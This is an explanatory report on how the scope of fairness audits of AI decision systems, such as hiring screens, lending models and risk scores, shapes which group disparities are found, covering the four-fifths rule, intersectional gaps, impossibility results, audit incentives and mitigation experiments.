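# How the scope of fairness audits shapes which disparities in AI systems are found and fixed

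## What a fairness audit measures and what sets its scope

A fairness audit tests whether an AI system gives different results to different groups of people. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, hospitals use them to identify patients at risk, and banks use them to decide on loans. The auditor takes one of these tasks, chooses groups to compare, such as women and men, and computes a measure for each group, such as the share selected for an interview. A difference between groups in outcomes or errors is called a disparity, and it is not necessarily unjust or unlawful.

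The scope of a fairness audit is what the auditor tests, and it can determine whether a system passes. pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by having them play online games, published an analysis in which no group's pass rate fell low enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment guidelines. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the company's records of about 4 million applications and also found no group below that threshold when they pooled them all. When they analyzed the same records separately for each job position, 10.62% of the positions with enough data failed the same standard for Black applicants.

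### Who carries out an audit

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by their relationship to the organisation under audit. Internal auditors work for the organisation. External auditors are outsiders it hires, typically under a contract that sets the scope. Third-party auditors are outsiders it did not hire, such as regulators, journalists or non-profit groups. The organisation may be a vendor, which builds the system, or a deployer, which uses it to make decisions, and the two often hold different records.

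Some audits combine features of these categories. In summer 2020, a team from Northeastern University examined pymetrics' software. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that the company gave the team access to its source code and paid for the work through a grant that the university received before the team delivered its findings. The auditors hid their test methods from the company and kept the right to publish bad results after giving it 30 days to fix any problem. They called this a cooperative audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked at pymetrics, though the auditors state that these four did not alter the methods or results.

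### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Audits of hiring tools mostly start from the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a screening tool passes 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

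Under its 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, a threshold known as the four-fifths rule. The tool in the example fails this rule and would have to pass 40 of the 100 Black applicants to meet it. An employer can still defend a tool that has adverse impact by showing that it validly predicts job performance.

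The ratio takes no account of how many people it rests on. If the tool passes 3 of 10 Black applicants and 5 of 10 white ones, the ratio is again 0.6, but a single extra pass would lift it to 0.8. So auditors also ask whether the difference is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would readily produce. Bommasani and colleagues use a standard test for this:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

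Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups together. For the shortfall to count as statistically significant, z must reach 1.96. If the groups had the same underlying rate, chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty. With 100 applicants in each group, p is 0.4, the denominator is about 0.069, and z is 0.20 / 0.069, or 2.9. With ten applicants in each group and the same selection rates, z is only 0.9. Below, "adverse impact" means a shortfall that fails the ratio test and is statistically significant.

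With large groups, the four-fifths rule can instead miss a real gap. If a tool passes 45% of 10,000 women and 50% of 10,000 men, z is about 7, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but the ratio of 0.9 is above the rule's 0.8 threshold. Under the EEOC's text, smaller differences can still count as adverse impact when they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues more generally that fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. It proposes calculating, for each group size, the smallest disparity the data could reveal.

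*KAISEN* (2026), which presents a method for auditing clinical risk models, notes that a finding of no disparity looks the same whether the model has none or the auditor tested the wrong attributes. An audit may also miss a disparity because the smallest group is too small to reveal it. In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026), a test on simulated cities detected only about one in five unfair cities at the effect size studied, so a pass was weak evidence of fairness.

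The legal basis for the four-fifths rule has become less secure. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing law on adverse impact may apply to AI hiring tools. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the commission's guidelines on disparate impact (liability for unequal outcomes regardless of the employer's intent) are unconstitutional. The commission then added rescinding the Uniform Guidelines to its agenda, which the National Law Review described as a statement of intent that left existing law unchanged. The commission has sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Researchers can keep using 0.8 as a benchmark whatever its legal status, but employers would have less reason to care about it if the guidelines were rescinded.

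### Errors and calibration

Selection rates also don't measure whether the decisions were right. For example, a model might flag patients for follow-up in two groups of 1,000, each with 100 sick people. In the first group it flags 80 sick patients and 20 healthy ones, and in the second 60 sick and 40 healthy. It flags 10% of each group, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but it misses 20 sick people in the first group and 40 in the second. This difference is an error-rate gap, which auditors may compute for false negatives, as here, or for false positives, the healthy people the model flags. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) lists equal selection rates and equal true positive rates (the share of real cases that the model catches) among the common benchmarks.

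A risk model is calibrated for a group if, among the people in that group it scores at 30%, about 30% fall ill, and likewise for every other score. If the model is calibrated for every group, a doctor can read a score the same way whichever group the patient belongs to. Calibration does not guarantee equal error rates, however. In an experiment on artificial patient data in *KAISEN*, the method that gave better calibration did not reliably even out errors between groups. A single overall fairness score would have hidden this conflict.

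### The choices that make up the scope

Before an audit can produce any of these numbers, someone has to choose eight things: the task, the groups, the metric, the outcome variable, the level of aggregation, the part of the process to examine, the data and the period it covers, and the auditor's level of access. Northeastern University's contract with pymetrics is a useful example of these choices because Wilson and colleagues published both what they examined and what they had agreed not to examine.

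The vendor usually determines the task by deciding which product to put forward. The Northeastern team examined only one of pymetrics' products, the game-based screening tool. Similarly, a company might submit its face-analysis software for a test of gender recognition while nobody tests its age estimation.

The groups an audit compares tend to come from the law. The pymetrics auditors used the EEOC's categories, five for race and ethnicity and two for gender. They agreed not to test intersectional subgroups, those that combine two or more attributes, such as Asian women, because the EEOC does not treat these as protected. The Uniform Guidelines do not cover age or disability, which other statutes cover. The law often supplies the metric too, and where it does not, the vendor picks one. The vendor, pymetrics, had picked the four-fifths rule, and the auditors agreed not to question it.

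The outcome variable is whatever the system treats as success. The vendor and deployer choose it long before an audit begins, and it is easy to overlook. At pymetrics, the employer named at least 50 current employees as examples, and the model scored applicants by how closely their gameplay resembled that of those employees. If the employer's view of who performs well is skewed, the model learns the skew. The Northeastern team did not examine whether the games measured anything relevant to the job, which they considered outside their expertise as computer scientists. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) proposes a scheme for auditing hiring systems that is meant to expose such assumptions.

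Whoever calculates the impact ratios often decides whether to compute one across all jobs (a pooled analysis) or one for each job (a per-position analysis). Bommasani and colleagues point out that, in an extreme case, a tool that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still select men and women at the same overall rate. They argue that the US guidelines call for per-position analysis because the guidelines are meant to identify discrimination by a single employer.

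Hiring also runs through several stages, and a vendor's audit normally covers only the vendor's own product. A test of the whole process can miss disparities within it, too. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, which was not a significant difference. It also found five disparities within the process, including an impact ratio of 0.786 between the sexes in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs. US regulators have deliberately accepted the risk of missing such disparities. Agencies following the "bottom line" policy in the Uniform Guidelines do not normally expect an employer to test each component of a selection process if the total process for the job has no adverse impact.

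The data and time period an audit covers depend on who keeps the records. The Northeastern audit covered the tests pymetrics ran before releasing a model, which used a set of more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each group. It left out the company's yearly re-tests on real applicants, who may not resemble the players in that set. Data on group membership often barely exist. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants for their race, and *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) observes that most institutions run their audits without complete demographic records.

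Unless a law compels access, the company decides how much auditors get. Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs of their own choosing and see the outputs. Some get less. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, the audit firm ORCAA, hired by another hiring vendor, HireVue, read the documentation for one assessment and talked to staff and outside stakeholders but ran no tests on the data or the models. The pymetrics auditors had source code, documents from seven completed client projects and the full data for one. Brookings points out that ORCAA depended on income from such audits, while the pymetrics auditors were academics with other income. Two cases prove little, but the incentive is clear, because a vendor that pays for an audit can have a say in nearly every choice that sets its scope.

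### The case for a narrow audit

A narrow audit is cheap, and others can repeat it. Cen and Alur favour standard black-box tests partly because the same test works on different vendors' systems and still works after a vendor changes how it trains its model. This makes results comparable across companies and years. An audit redesigned each time may go deeper, but its results can't be compared with earlier ones.

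A fixed test also leaves less room to choose tests that make a system look good. Brookings compares algorithmic auditing with financial accounting, where auditing standards restrict the decisions an auditor can make. Algorithmic auditing has had no equivalent standards, so a review of HireVue's documents and an inspection of pymetrics' code could both be called audits.

Auditors who ask a precise question can get a definite answer. Wilson and colleagues tried and failed to slip a biased model past pymetrics' checks by feeding in manipulated training data, as a dishonest client might by having one employee play the games 50 times under different names. Every path through the code ended at the four-fifths test, and every biased model was flagged. A data scientist could in principle still have uploaded a model without running the test, and the company guarded against that with a checklist of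 more than 100 questions and a second reviewer. A broader question, such as whether the system is fair, would not have allowed so firm a result. But the result covers only what the auditors tested, so it is compatible with the adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues later found among real applicants.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics of narrow audits tend to conflate three claims, though each could be true without the next: that such audits miss disparities, that vendors improve the audited measures more than others, and that improving an audited measure makes other things worse.

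Suppose auditors test a product's error rates by sex but not by age. The vendor then cuts the gap between the sexes from 20 percentage points to 5, and a researcher who measures the age gap for the first time finds that it is 20 points. The audit missed a disparity, but without an age figure from before the audit, nobody can tell whether that disparity grew, shrank or stayed the same. If the age gap was also 20 points before the audit, the vendor reduced only the gap that the auditors tested. If it was 12, it grew while the tested gap shrank. If it was 35, both gaps fell by 15 points.

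Auditing one system both narrowly and widely is enough to show that narrow audits miss disparities, provided there is enough data to rule out chance. A narrow audit may miss a disparity of any size because it does not measure it. Showing that audits improve the outcomes they test more than others requires measuring untested outcomes both before and after the audit. Comparison with similar vendors that nobody audited also helps, because products improve for many reasons and auditors may well have started with the worst gap, which had the most room to shrink.

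A mitigation is a change to the data, model or decision threshold meant to reduce a disparity. Showing that a mitigation causes harm requires a comparison in which nothing else differs. Researchers can train the same model with and without it and compare outcomes it did not target. They need each group's results as well as the gap between groups, because a gap can also close through levelling down, where the better-off group does worse. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* warns of a worse case, in which a developer reduces a disparity by degrading the model for everyone, and an audit that reports race and sex separately records a real reduction.

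## Theory: why a system can pass fixed tests and still treat subgroups unequally

A selection rate is an average over everyone in a group, so two groups can have equal rates while the people within them fare very differently. Suppose a tool screens 400 job applicants, 100 from each combination of sex and ethnic group, and passes these numbers:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
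| Men | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Women | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Both sexes | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

An auditor who compares men with women finds that 40% of each pass, for an impact ratio of 1.0. Comparing group A with group B gives the same result. But only 20% of the women in group A pass, against 60% of the men in group A, an impact ratio of 0.33. The significance test described above gives a z of 5.8 for this difference, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The pass rate for men in group B is also 20%. An auditor who looks only at the totals would not find these disparities by collecting more data, because the totals are equal.

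Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this pattern in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. The paper applies the term to "intentional or inadvertent" cases, although electoral gerrymandering is deliberate. A résumé model might produce the pattern inadvertently by giving credit for experience in two occupations, one that employs mostly men from group A and another that employs mostly women from group B. Kearns and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. They also found similar violations after applying standard machine learning methods to real datasets.

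In the table, two large disparities happen to cancel. Small disparities that add up can also go undetected under the four-fifths rule. Suppose the four combinations are equal in size and the tool passes 60% of men in group A, 51% of women in group A, 51% of men in group B and 43% of women in group B. The impact ratio is 0.85 for women and 0.85 for group B, so an auditor who checks sex and ethnicity separately reports no problem. But the ratio for women in group B compared with men in group A is 0.72.

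Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, work out when single-attribute results are enough to calculate the gap for a combination of attributes. They measure a gap as the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' rates. If the attributes are statistically independent, both in the population and among people who receive the same decision, the logarithms add and so the ratios multiply. Two attributes with a ratio of 0.85 each would then give a combined ratio of 0.72, and three with a ratio of 0.9 each would give 0.73. But they consider these conditions too strong to expect in practice. They also cite experiments in which the worst gap for any combination was sometimes unrelated to the worst single-attribute gap, sometimes correlated with it and sometimes equal to it. So an auditor usually can't infer one from the other and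 has to measure both.

*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proves that a system that meets its fairness measure for combinations of attributes also meets it for each attribute alone. The same holds for selection rates, because the rate for all women is an average of the rates for women in group A and women in group B, so it can't fall below the lower of the two. If every combination has a rate at least 0.8 times that of the best-treated combination, then so does every single-attribute group.

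But the number of combinations grows quickly, to 1,024 for ten yes-or-no attributes, and no system can treat every conceivable subgroup equally. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the subgroup made up of the people it misclassifies. So even when algorithms search for harmed subgroups, someone has to decide which kinds of subgroup to include.

### Pooling across jobs

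Disparities can also cancel when an auditor averages over jobs, even if they are less extreme than in the earlier example of doctors and nurses. Suppose 100 people from group X and 100 from group Y apply for each of two jobs. For one job the tool selects 60% of X and 40% of Y, and for the other it selects 40% of X and 60% of Y. The impact ratio is 0.67 within each job but 1.0 when the jobs are pooled, because the tool selects 100 of 200 applicants from each group overall.

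Pooling results across jobs can also produce a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose one job selects half of its applicants and another selects a tenth, and both rates are the same for every group. If 80 of 100 people from group X and 20 of 100 from group Y apply for the job that selects half, and the rest apply for the other job, the tool selects 42 people from X and 18 from Y, a pooled impact ratio of 0.43. It may still be worth investigating, for example, why so few people from group Y apply for the job with the higher selection rate, but changing the screening tool would not fix that.

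The same arithmetic applies to an audit that averages over regions or years. Measuring how often it matters in real hiring requires records such as those Bommasani and colleagues obtained from pymetrics.

### Measures that cannot all be equal

A vendor could in principle remove the disparities described so far. Others are mathematically unavoidable once the vendor meets a particular standard. The best-known dispute over this concerns COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

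Both were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected by an equation that holds for any yes-or-no rating:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend, which is what Northpointe compared. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating, and FNR is the share of reoffenders with a low-risk rating. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so p/(1 − p) was 1.04 and 0.64 respectively. Even if COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for both groups, a Black defendant who did not reoffend would have been 1.6 times as likely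 as a white one to get a high-risk rating.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that can take many values. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who turn out to be real cases have the same average score in both groups, and people who turn out not to be real cases also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

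The core of the argument is short. Call the average score of real cases x and that of everyone else y, the same in both groups. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate p, so

p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y.

If prediction is perfect, x is 1 and y is 0, and the equation holds for any p. Otherwise x and y determine p, and because x and y are the same for both groups, the base rates must be the same too. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal, so allowing a small tolerance doesn't remove the conflict.

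To see what this means for a vendor, suppose a lender wants a model that refuses people who would default. Of 1,000 applicants in group X, 400 would default, and of 1,000 in group Y, 200 would. A regulator might tell the vendor to make refusals equally reliable, so that the same share of refused applicants in each group would have defaulted. Or it might ask for equal error rates. These are possible results:

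| | Equal reliability, X | Equal reliability, Y | Equal error rates, X | Equal error rates, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 400 | 200 | 360 | 230 |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 100 (25%) | 50 (25%) | 60 (17%) | 80 (35%) |
| Share of defaulters refused | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 17% | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

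A vendor that makes refusals equally reliable turns away good borrowers from group X 2.7 times as often as those from group Y. It could lower X's rate to Y's without changing the reliability of refusals, but it would then catch only 28% of X's defaulters instead of 75%. If the vendor equalises error rates instead, a refusal is about twice as likely to be a mistake for someone in group Y as for someone in group X. The impact ratio for approvals is 0.75 under equal reliability, which fails the four-fifths rule, and 0.83 under equal error rates, which passes. In either case, an auditor who checks only the standard the regulator chose would find equal treatment.

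The remaining gap can be small. If two groups have base rates of 40% and 38%, and their reliability and miss rates are equal, the first group's false positive rate is only about 1.09 times the second's. The base rates may also be skewed by the records they come from. In criminal justice, the recorded outcome is often a new arrest, so a group that the police watch more closely will have a higher base rate even if it commits no more crime.

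Auditing more measures can show which group bears which kind of error, but it can't produce a system that passes all of them, so someone has to choose which measures to satisfy. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend how to choose, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept that no statistical criterion settles.

### Where a vendor puts its effort

This arithmetic holds whatever the vendor wants, but an audit also gives the vendor a reason to work on some disparities before others. Economists have a standard model of this incentive, from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach the basic skills on the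 test.

In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Pay rises in proportion to these noisy measurements of performance. The worker does some work even without a bonus. In the main version, the cost of effort depends only on the total, so each extra hour on a rewarded task raises the cost of an hour on any other task. A higher reward for one task therefore draws effort away from the rest. This result follows largely from the assumption about cost, and Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider what happens without it.

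A small example in the same spirit shows how much the assumption matters. A vendor spends *a* weeks reducing the gap between the sexes and *b* weeks reducing the gap between age groups, at a cost of

½a² + ½b² + c·a·b − 6(a + b).

The last term stands for the reasons the vendor already has to work on both gaps, such as customer complaints, and c describes how work on one gap affects the cost of working on the other. Without an audit, the vendor minimises its total cost when a + cb = 6 and b + ca = 6. An audit of the sex gap adds a reward of 3 for each week spent on that gap, which changes the first equation to a + cb = 9 and leaves the second unchanged.

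| Relation between the two tasks | Weeks without an audit (sex, age) | Weeks with an audit of the sex gap (sex, age) |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (c = 0.5) | 4, 4 | 8, 2 |
| They are unrelated (c = 0) | 6, 6 | 9, 6 |
| They help each other (c = −0.5) | 12, 12 | 16, 14 |

The same audit halves the work on the age gap when the tasks compete and increases it when work on one helps with the other. The tasks are likely to compete if one small team has a fixed deadline. Work on one helps with the other if the gaps have a shared cause. For example, if a company trained its face-analysis software mostly on photographs of young men, collecting more photographs of older women should reduce both gaps. A team that has learned to measure one gap can also measure the next with less effort. Even when the tasks compete, the age gap may not grow, and the vendor may only reduce it less than it otherwise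 would have.

The prediction of neglect can fail for other reasons. A vendor that was doing nothing about age has no effort to take away. Another vendor may be able to hire more people or give the two tasks to separate teams. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure ones in another. Many audits also have a pass mark, such as 0.8, so a vendor that has reached it gains little by going further and can turn to something else.

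*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that if a system keeps maximising a goal that leaves out some attributes, and the process eventually settles, the omitted attributes end up at their minimum, provided all the attributes compete for limited resources. This is a reasonable worry about an automated training process with one numerical target. It is less relevant to a company that wants a certificate, because the company can stop optimising once it qualifies.

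The right response to effort shifting depends on how much the unmeasured task matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be best to pay a fixed wage with no performance rewards, even when one task is easy to measure. The audit equivalent would be to drop a narrow audit if a wider one is impossible. But their proof, about a home-remodelling contractor, assumes that the job is worthless if the contractor neglects the unmeasured part. That assumption doesn't carry over well to audits, because closing a serious gap between the sexes is worth something even if the age gap stays the same. A narrow audit can therefore still do more good than harm if it starts with the worst gap.

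Burnat and Davidson (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to audits in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*. In their model, an auditor publishes harm statistics for several subgroups, adding random noise to protect the privacy of the people in the data. The auditor has limited capacity to make some statistics more precise and to follow up on them. The developer sees how the auditor has divided that capacity and chooses the mitigation that minimises its exposure plus its costs, so it works hardest on the statistics the auditor can see most clearly.

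In one of Burnat and Davidson's examples, three groups each start with a harm of 1. If the auditor treats them alike, the developer reduces the harm to 0.84 in each. If the auditor concentrates on the first group, harm falls to 0.69 in that group but only to 0.95 in the other two. Whether this is an improvement depends on the weights. The example counts harm to the first group three times, so concentrating on it lowers the weighted total from 4.19 to 3.97, but it raises the unweighted total from 2.51 to 2.59. Burnat and Davidson prove that strategic behaviour makes things worse in one symmetric case with two statistics, and say that in general it can make them better or worse. Their model also assumes that work on one statistic never improves another, which rules out shared causes.

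### When a legal test becomes a development target

US courts compare selection rates after the fact, among the people who actually applied, to decide whether an employer has to justify its hiring practice. Developers now make the same comparison while they build a model. Raghavan and Kim describe a common routine in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. The vendor builds a model and compares selection rates across groups. If it finds significant differences, it removes the inputs that contribute to them, rebuilds the model, and repeats the process until the model passes. In an automated version from the research literature, the developer sets the training algorithm to find the most accurate model whose impact ratio is at least 0.8.

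It's hard to know how many vendors do this. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic hiring assessments in April 2019. Three, including pymetrics, cited the four-fifths rule, and another three referred to adverse impact. Most of the others mentioned bias only in general terms, and three did not mention it at all. The websites may not reflect what the companies do internally.

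An employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so it is hard to check whether its decisions were right. A developer, however, has a training dataset that includes outcomes, and could use it to check errors and calibration for each group. A developer that optimises for selection rates alone ignores that information. Raghavan and Kim note that a model that selects people at random passes any test of selection rates. More realistically, a model might identify good candidates well among men and poorly among women. It can pass by selecting equal shares of both, while rejecting many of the best women and leaving the employer disappointed with some of the people it hired.

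Whether a model passes also depends on the dataset it is tested on. A court can look at the people who actually applied, but a developer has to guess who will apply. Raghavan and Kim observe that a model with equal selection rates in New York City may not have them in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. They add that there may be no useful model that passes in two different places, which is a problem for a vendor that sells one product to many employers.

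The result also depends on the pass mark. Suppose half of group X and half of group Y score above 60, but 10% of X and only 2% of Y score above 90. With a pass mark of 60, the impact ratio is 1.0. If the groups are equal in size, an employer that interviews only candidates who score above 90 would still see five people from X for every one from Y. Lowering the pass mark can also satisfy the four-fifths rule without narrowing the gap between groups. A tool that passes 30% of one group and 20% of another has an impact ratio of 0.67. If the vendor lowers the pass mark until the tool passes 80% and 70%, the ratio rises to 0.875. The gap is still 10 percentage points, and whoever makes the next cut now does more of the selecting.

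Raghavan and Kim want to keep these tests. Comparing selection rates has an advantage over more sophisticated measures because it does not rely on past outcomes, which may themselves reflect discrimination. If managers used to give women unfairly low performance ratings, a model that reproduces those ratings will look accurate for both sexes, and only the selection rates will show a gap. Raghavan and Kim want developers to report accuracy and calibration for each group alongside selection rates. They also argue that passing an audit should not protect a company from later legal challenge, since immunity would give it a reason to manipulate the audit.

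### Choosing among many models

The tests also put pressure on vendors to look for less discriminatory models, which often exist. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) relies on model multiplicity, which means that for most prediction problems, many models are about equally accurate but make different predictions for individuals. Unless a company happens to have built the least discriminatory of these models, another exists with indistinguishable accuracy and a smaller disparity. The paper argues that a company can almost certainly find such a model with some effort, though not necessarily the least discriminatory one.

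A vendor that searches in this way may be honest, and its product may improve, but it chooses by the gap it measures. Suppose it has 100 equally accurate models and takes the one with the smallest gap between the sexes. If the models' age gaps are unrelated to their sex gaps, the chosen model's age gap should be about average. If the two gaps tend to rise and fall together, the search reduces both. If models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, the vendor will tend to pick a model with a large age gap without knowing it. As with effort, the result depends on how the gaps are related, which the vendor can't know without measuring both.

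Searching through many models for one with a small gap also makes the measured gap less trustworthy. Suppose ten models all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will be about 5.4 points on average. With 100 models, it will be about 2.5 points. In both cases, the chosen model's gap on new applicants will average 10 points.

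*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) named this problem after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report one that happens to be statistically significant. D-hacking can be deliberate or inadvertent. The researchers trained four types of model to predict outcomes in mortgage data from Boston, using software meant to reduce the difference in selection rates between men and women. They repeated this with ten different random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, was the least fair of the four, with an average difference of 20.1 percentage points, compared with 9.0 to 10.6 for the others. On its best division, though, its difference was 6.7 points, lower than that of any other model on the same data. A developer who happened to use only that division would have chosen the model that was least fair on average,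 believing it was the fairest.

They then tested what happens when the population changes. A logistic regression model trained in Boston's Suffolk County had a difference of 8.7 points when tested there and 30.6 when tested in a more rural area nearby. Of four models trained on income data from California, the one that looked fairest there, with a difference of 3.3 points, ranked third in Tennessee, with 11.5. The difference for one of the mortgage models stayed small, rising from 1.1 points to 2.7. These demonstrations used public datasets, so they show that the problem can be large, but not how often vendors run into it.

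*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) relays a related warning that if the law requires companies to report fairness improvements on their training data, those improvements may not hold on other data. Black and colleagues recommend that developers record every analysis they run and commit to their fairness tests in advance. Some companies may set out to deceive their auditors, but all the effects described here can occur without deception, through honest optimisation.

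### What only data can settle

One worked example is enough to prove that a tool can pass separate tests for two attributes and still fail badly for a combination of them. The incompatibility results are stronger because they apply to every imperfect model wherever base rates differ between groups.

The theory of incentives is weaker because it can explain opposite outcomes. If an untested gap grows after an audit, an economist can say that the tasks competed for effort, and if it shrinks, that the tested and untested gaps had a shared cause. The theory can't predict which will happen until someone has measured how the gaps are related and how companies behave. Burnat and Davidson say that nobody has yet tested whether real developers respond to an audit as their model assumes.

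## Controlled experiments: what happens to untested disparities when tested ones are reduced

Several research groups have applied mitigations and measured disparities the mitigations did not target. Most of their experiments use either classifiers, which sort people into categories such as good and bad credit risks, or language models, which generate text and which some employers now use to screen résumés.

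### Mitigating one attribute and measuring another

*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested whether applying a bias mitigation to one protected attribute widens the gap on another. The researchers trained four common types of classifier on five public datasets, each of which records sex plus either race or age. The models predicted income, reoffending, loan default and, in two datasets, use of healthcare. The researchers applied 11 published mitigations to one attribute at a time and measured the gap on the other in three ways, based on selection rates and error rates. This gave 120 comparisons per mitigation, each averaged over 20 runs.

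On average, the mitigations widened the untargeted gap in 57.5% of comparisons, but a mitigation that changed that gap at random would also widen it about half the time. The share of comparisons in which the gap grew by a large and statistically significant amount is more informative. It averaged 29.1% and ranged from 1.7% to 69.2% depending on the mitigation. The table shows seven of the 11 mitigations. Its last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers targeted both attributes at once and measured the largest gap between any two intersectional subgroups.

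| Mitigation | How it works | Untargeted gap grew | Untargeted gap grew by a large amount | Largest subgroup gap shrank with both attributes targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds artificial training examples | 88.3% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Reject option classification | Changes decisions the model is unsure about | 85.0% | 68.3% | 6.7% |
| Meta fair classifier | Changes the training objective | 81.7% | 69.2% | 28.3% |
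| Adversarial debiasing | Penalises predictions that reveal the attribute | 64.2% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Reweighting | Gives some training examples more weight | 49.2% | 2.5% | 90.0% |
| MAAT | Combines a model trained for accuracy with one trained for fairness | 29.2% | 4.2% | 98.3% |
| Equalised odds processing | Adjusts final decisions to even out error rates | 22.5% | 3.3% | 85.0% |

Reject option classification shows how the harm can arise. It changes only the model's low-confidence decisions, giving the favourable outcome to the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one to the advantaged group. Suppose a lender uses it to reduce a gap between men and women. Chen, Sarro and colleagues explain that the model's confidence tends to be low for white women and non-white men, because each group has one advantaged and one disadvantaged attribute. If 100 applicants from each group are low-confidence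 cases, and the model would have approved half of each, the method gives loans to all 100 white women and none of the non-white men. The gap between the sexes shrinks, but white applicants gain 50 loans and non-white applicants lose 50.

The researchers suspected that this harm would be smaller where the same people tend to be advantaged on both attributes, since helping one disadvantaged group then helps the other. Across their ten tasks, harm tended to be less frequent where the attributes overlapped more (correlation −0.64). This evidence is thin because the attributes were almost unrelated in every dataset. The two healthcare datasets also had nearly identical overlap, yet the untargeted gap grew in 64% to 74% of comparisons in one and 49% to 52% in the other.

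The last column of the table is more useful to a developer. Reweighting widened the untargeted gap about half the time when it targeted only one attribute, but narrowed the largest subgroup gap in 90% of comparisons when it targeted both. Targeting both lowered accuracy only slightly more than targeting one. Across all 11 mitigations, accuracy fell by 2.1% on average with one target and by 2.4% with two. F1-score, a measure that penalises a model for neglecting the rarer outcome, fell by 0.8% and 1.7% respectively. So a developer who knows about the second attribute can often protect it with little loss of performance, at least with two attributes and a well-chosen method.

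### Who gains and who loses when a gap closes

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study by the same lead researcher, tested eight mitigations on similar datasets and measured each group's results separately. The selection rate of the disadvantaged group rose significantly in 64.1% of cases and fell in 3.1%. For the advantaged group, it fell in 52.0% and rose in 7.4%. With reweighting, for example, the average selection rate fell from 48.9% to 44.6% in the advantaged group and rose from 34.8% to 38.5% in the disadvantaged group.

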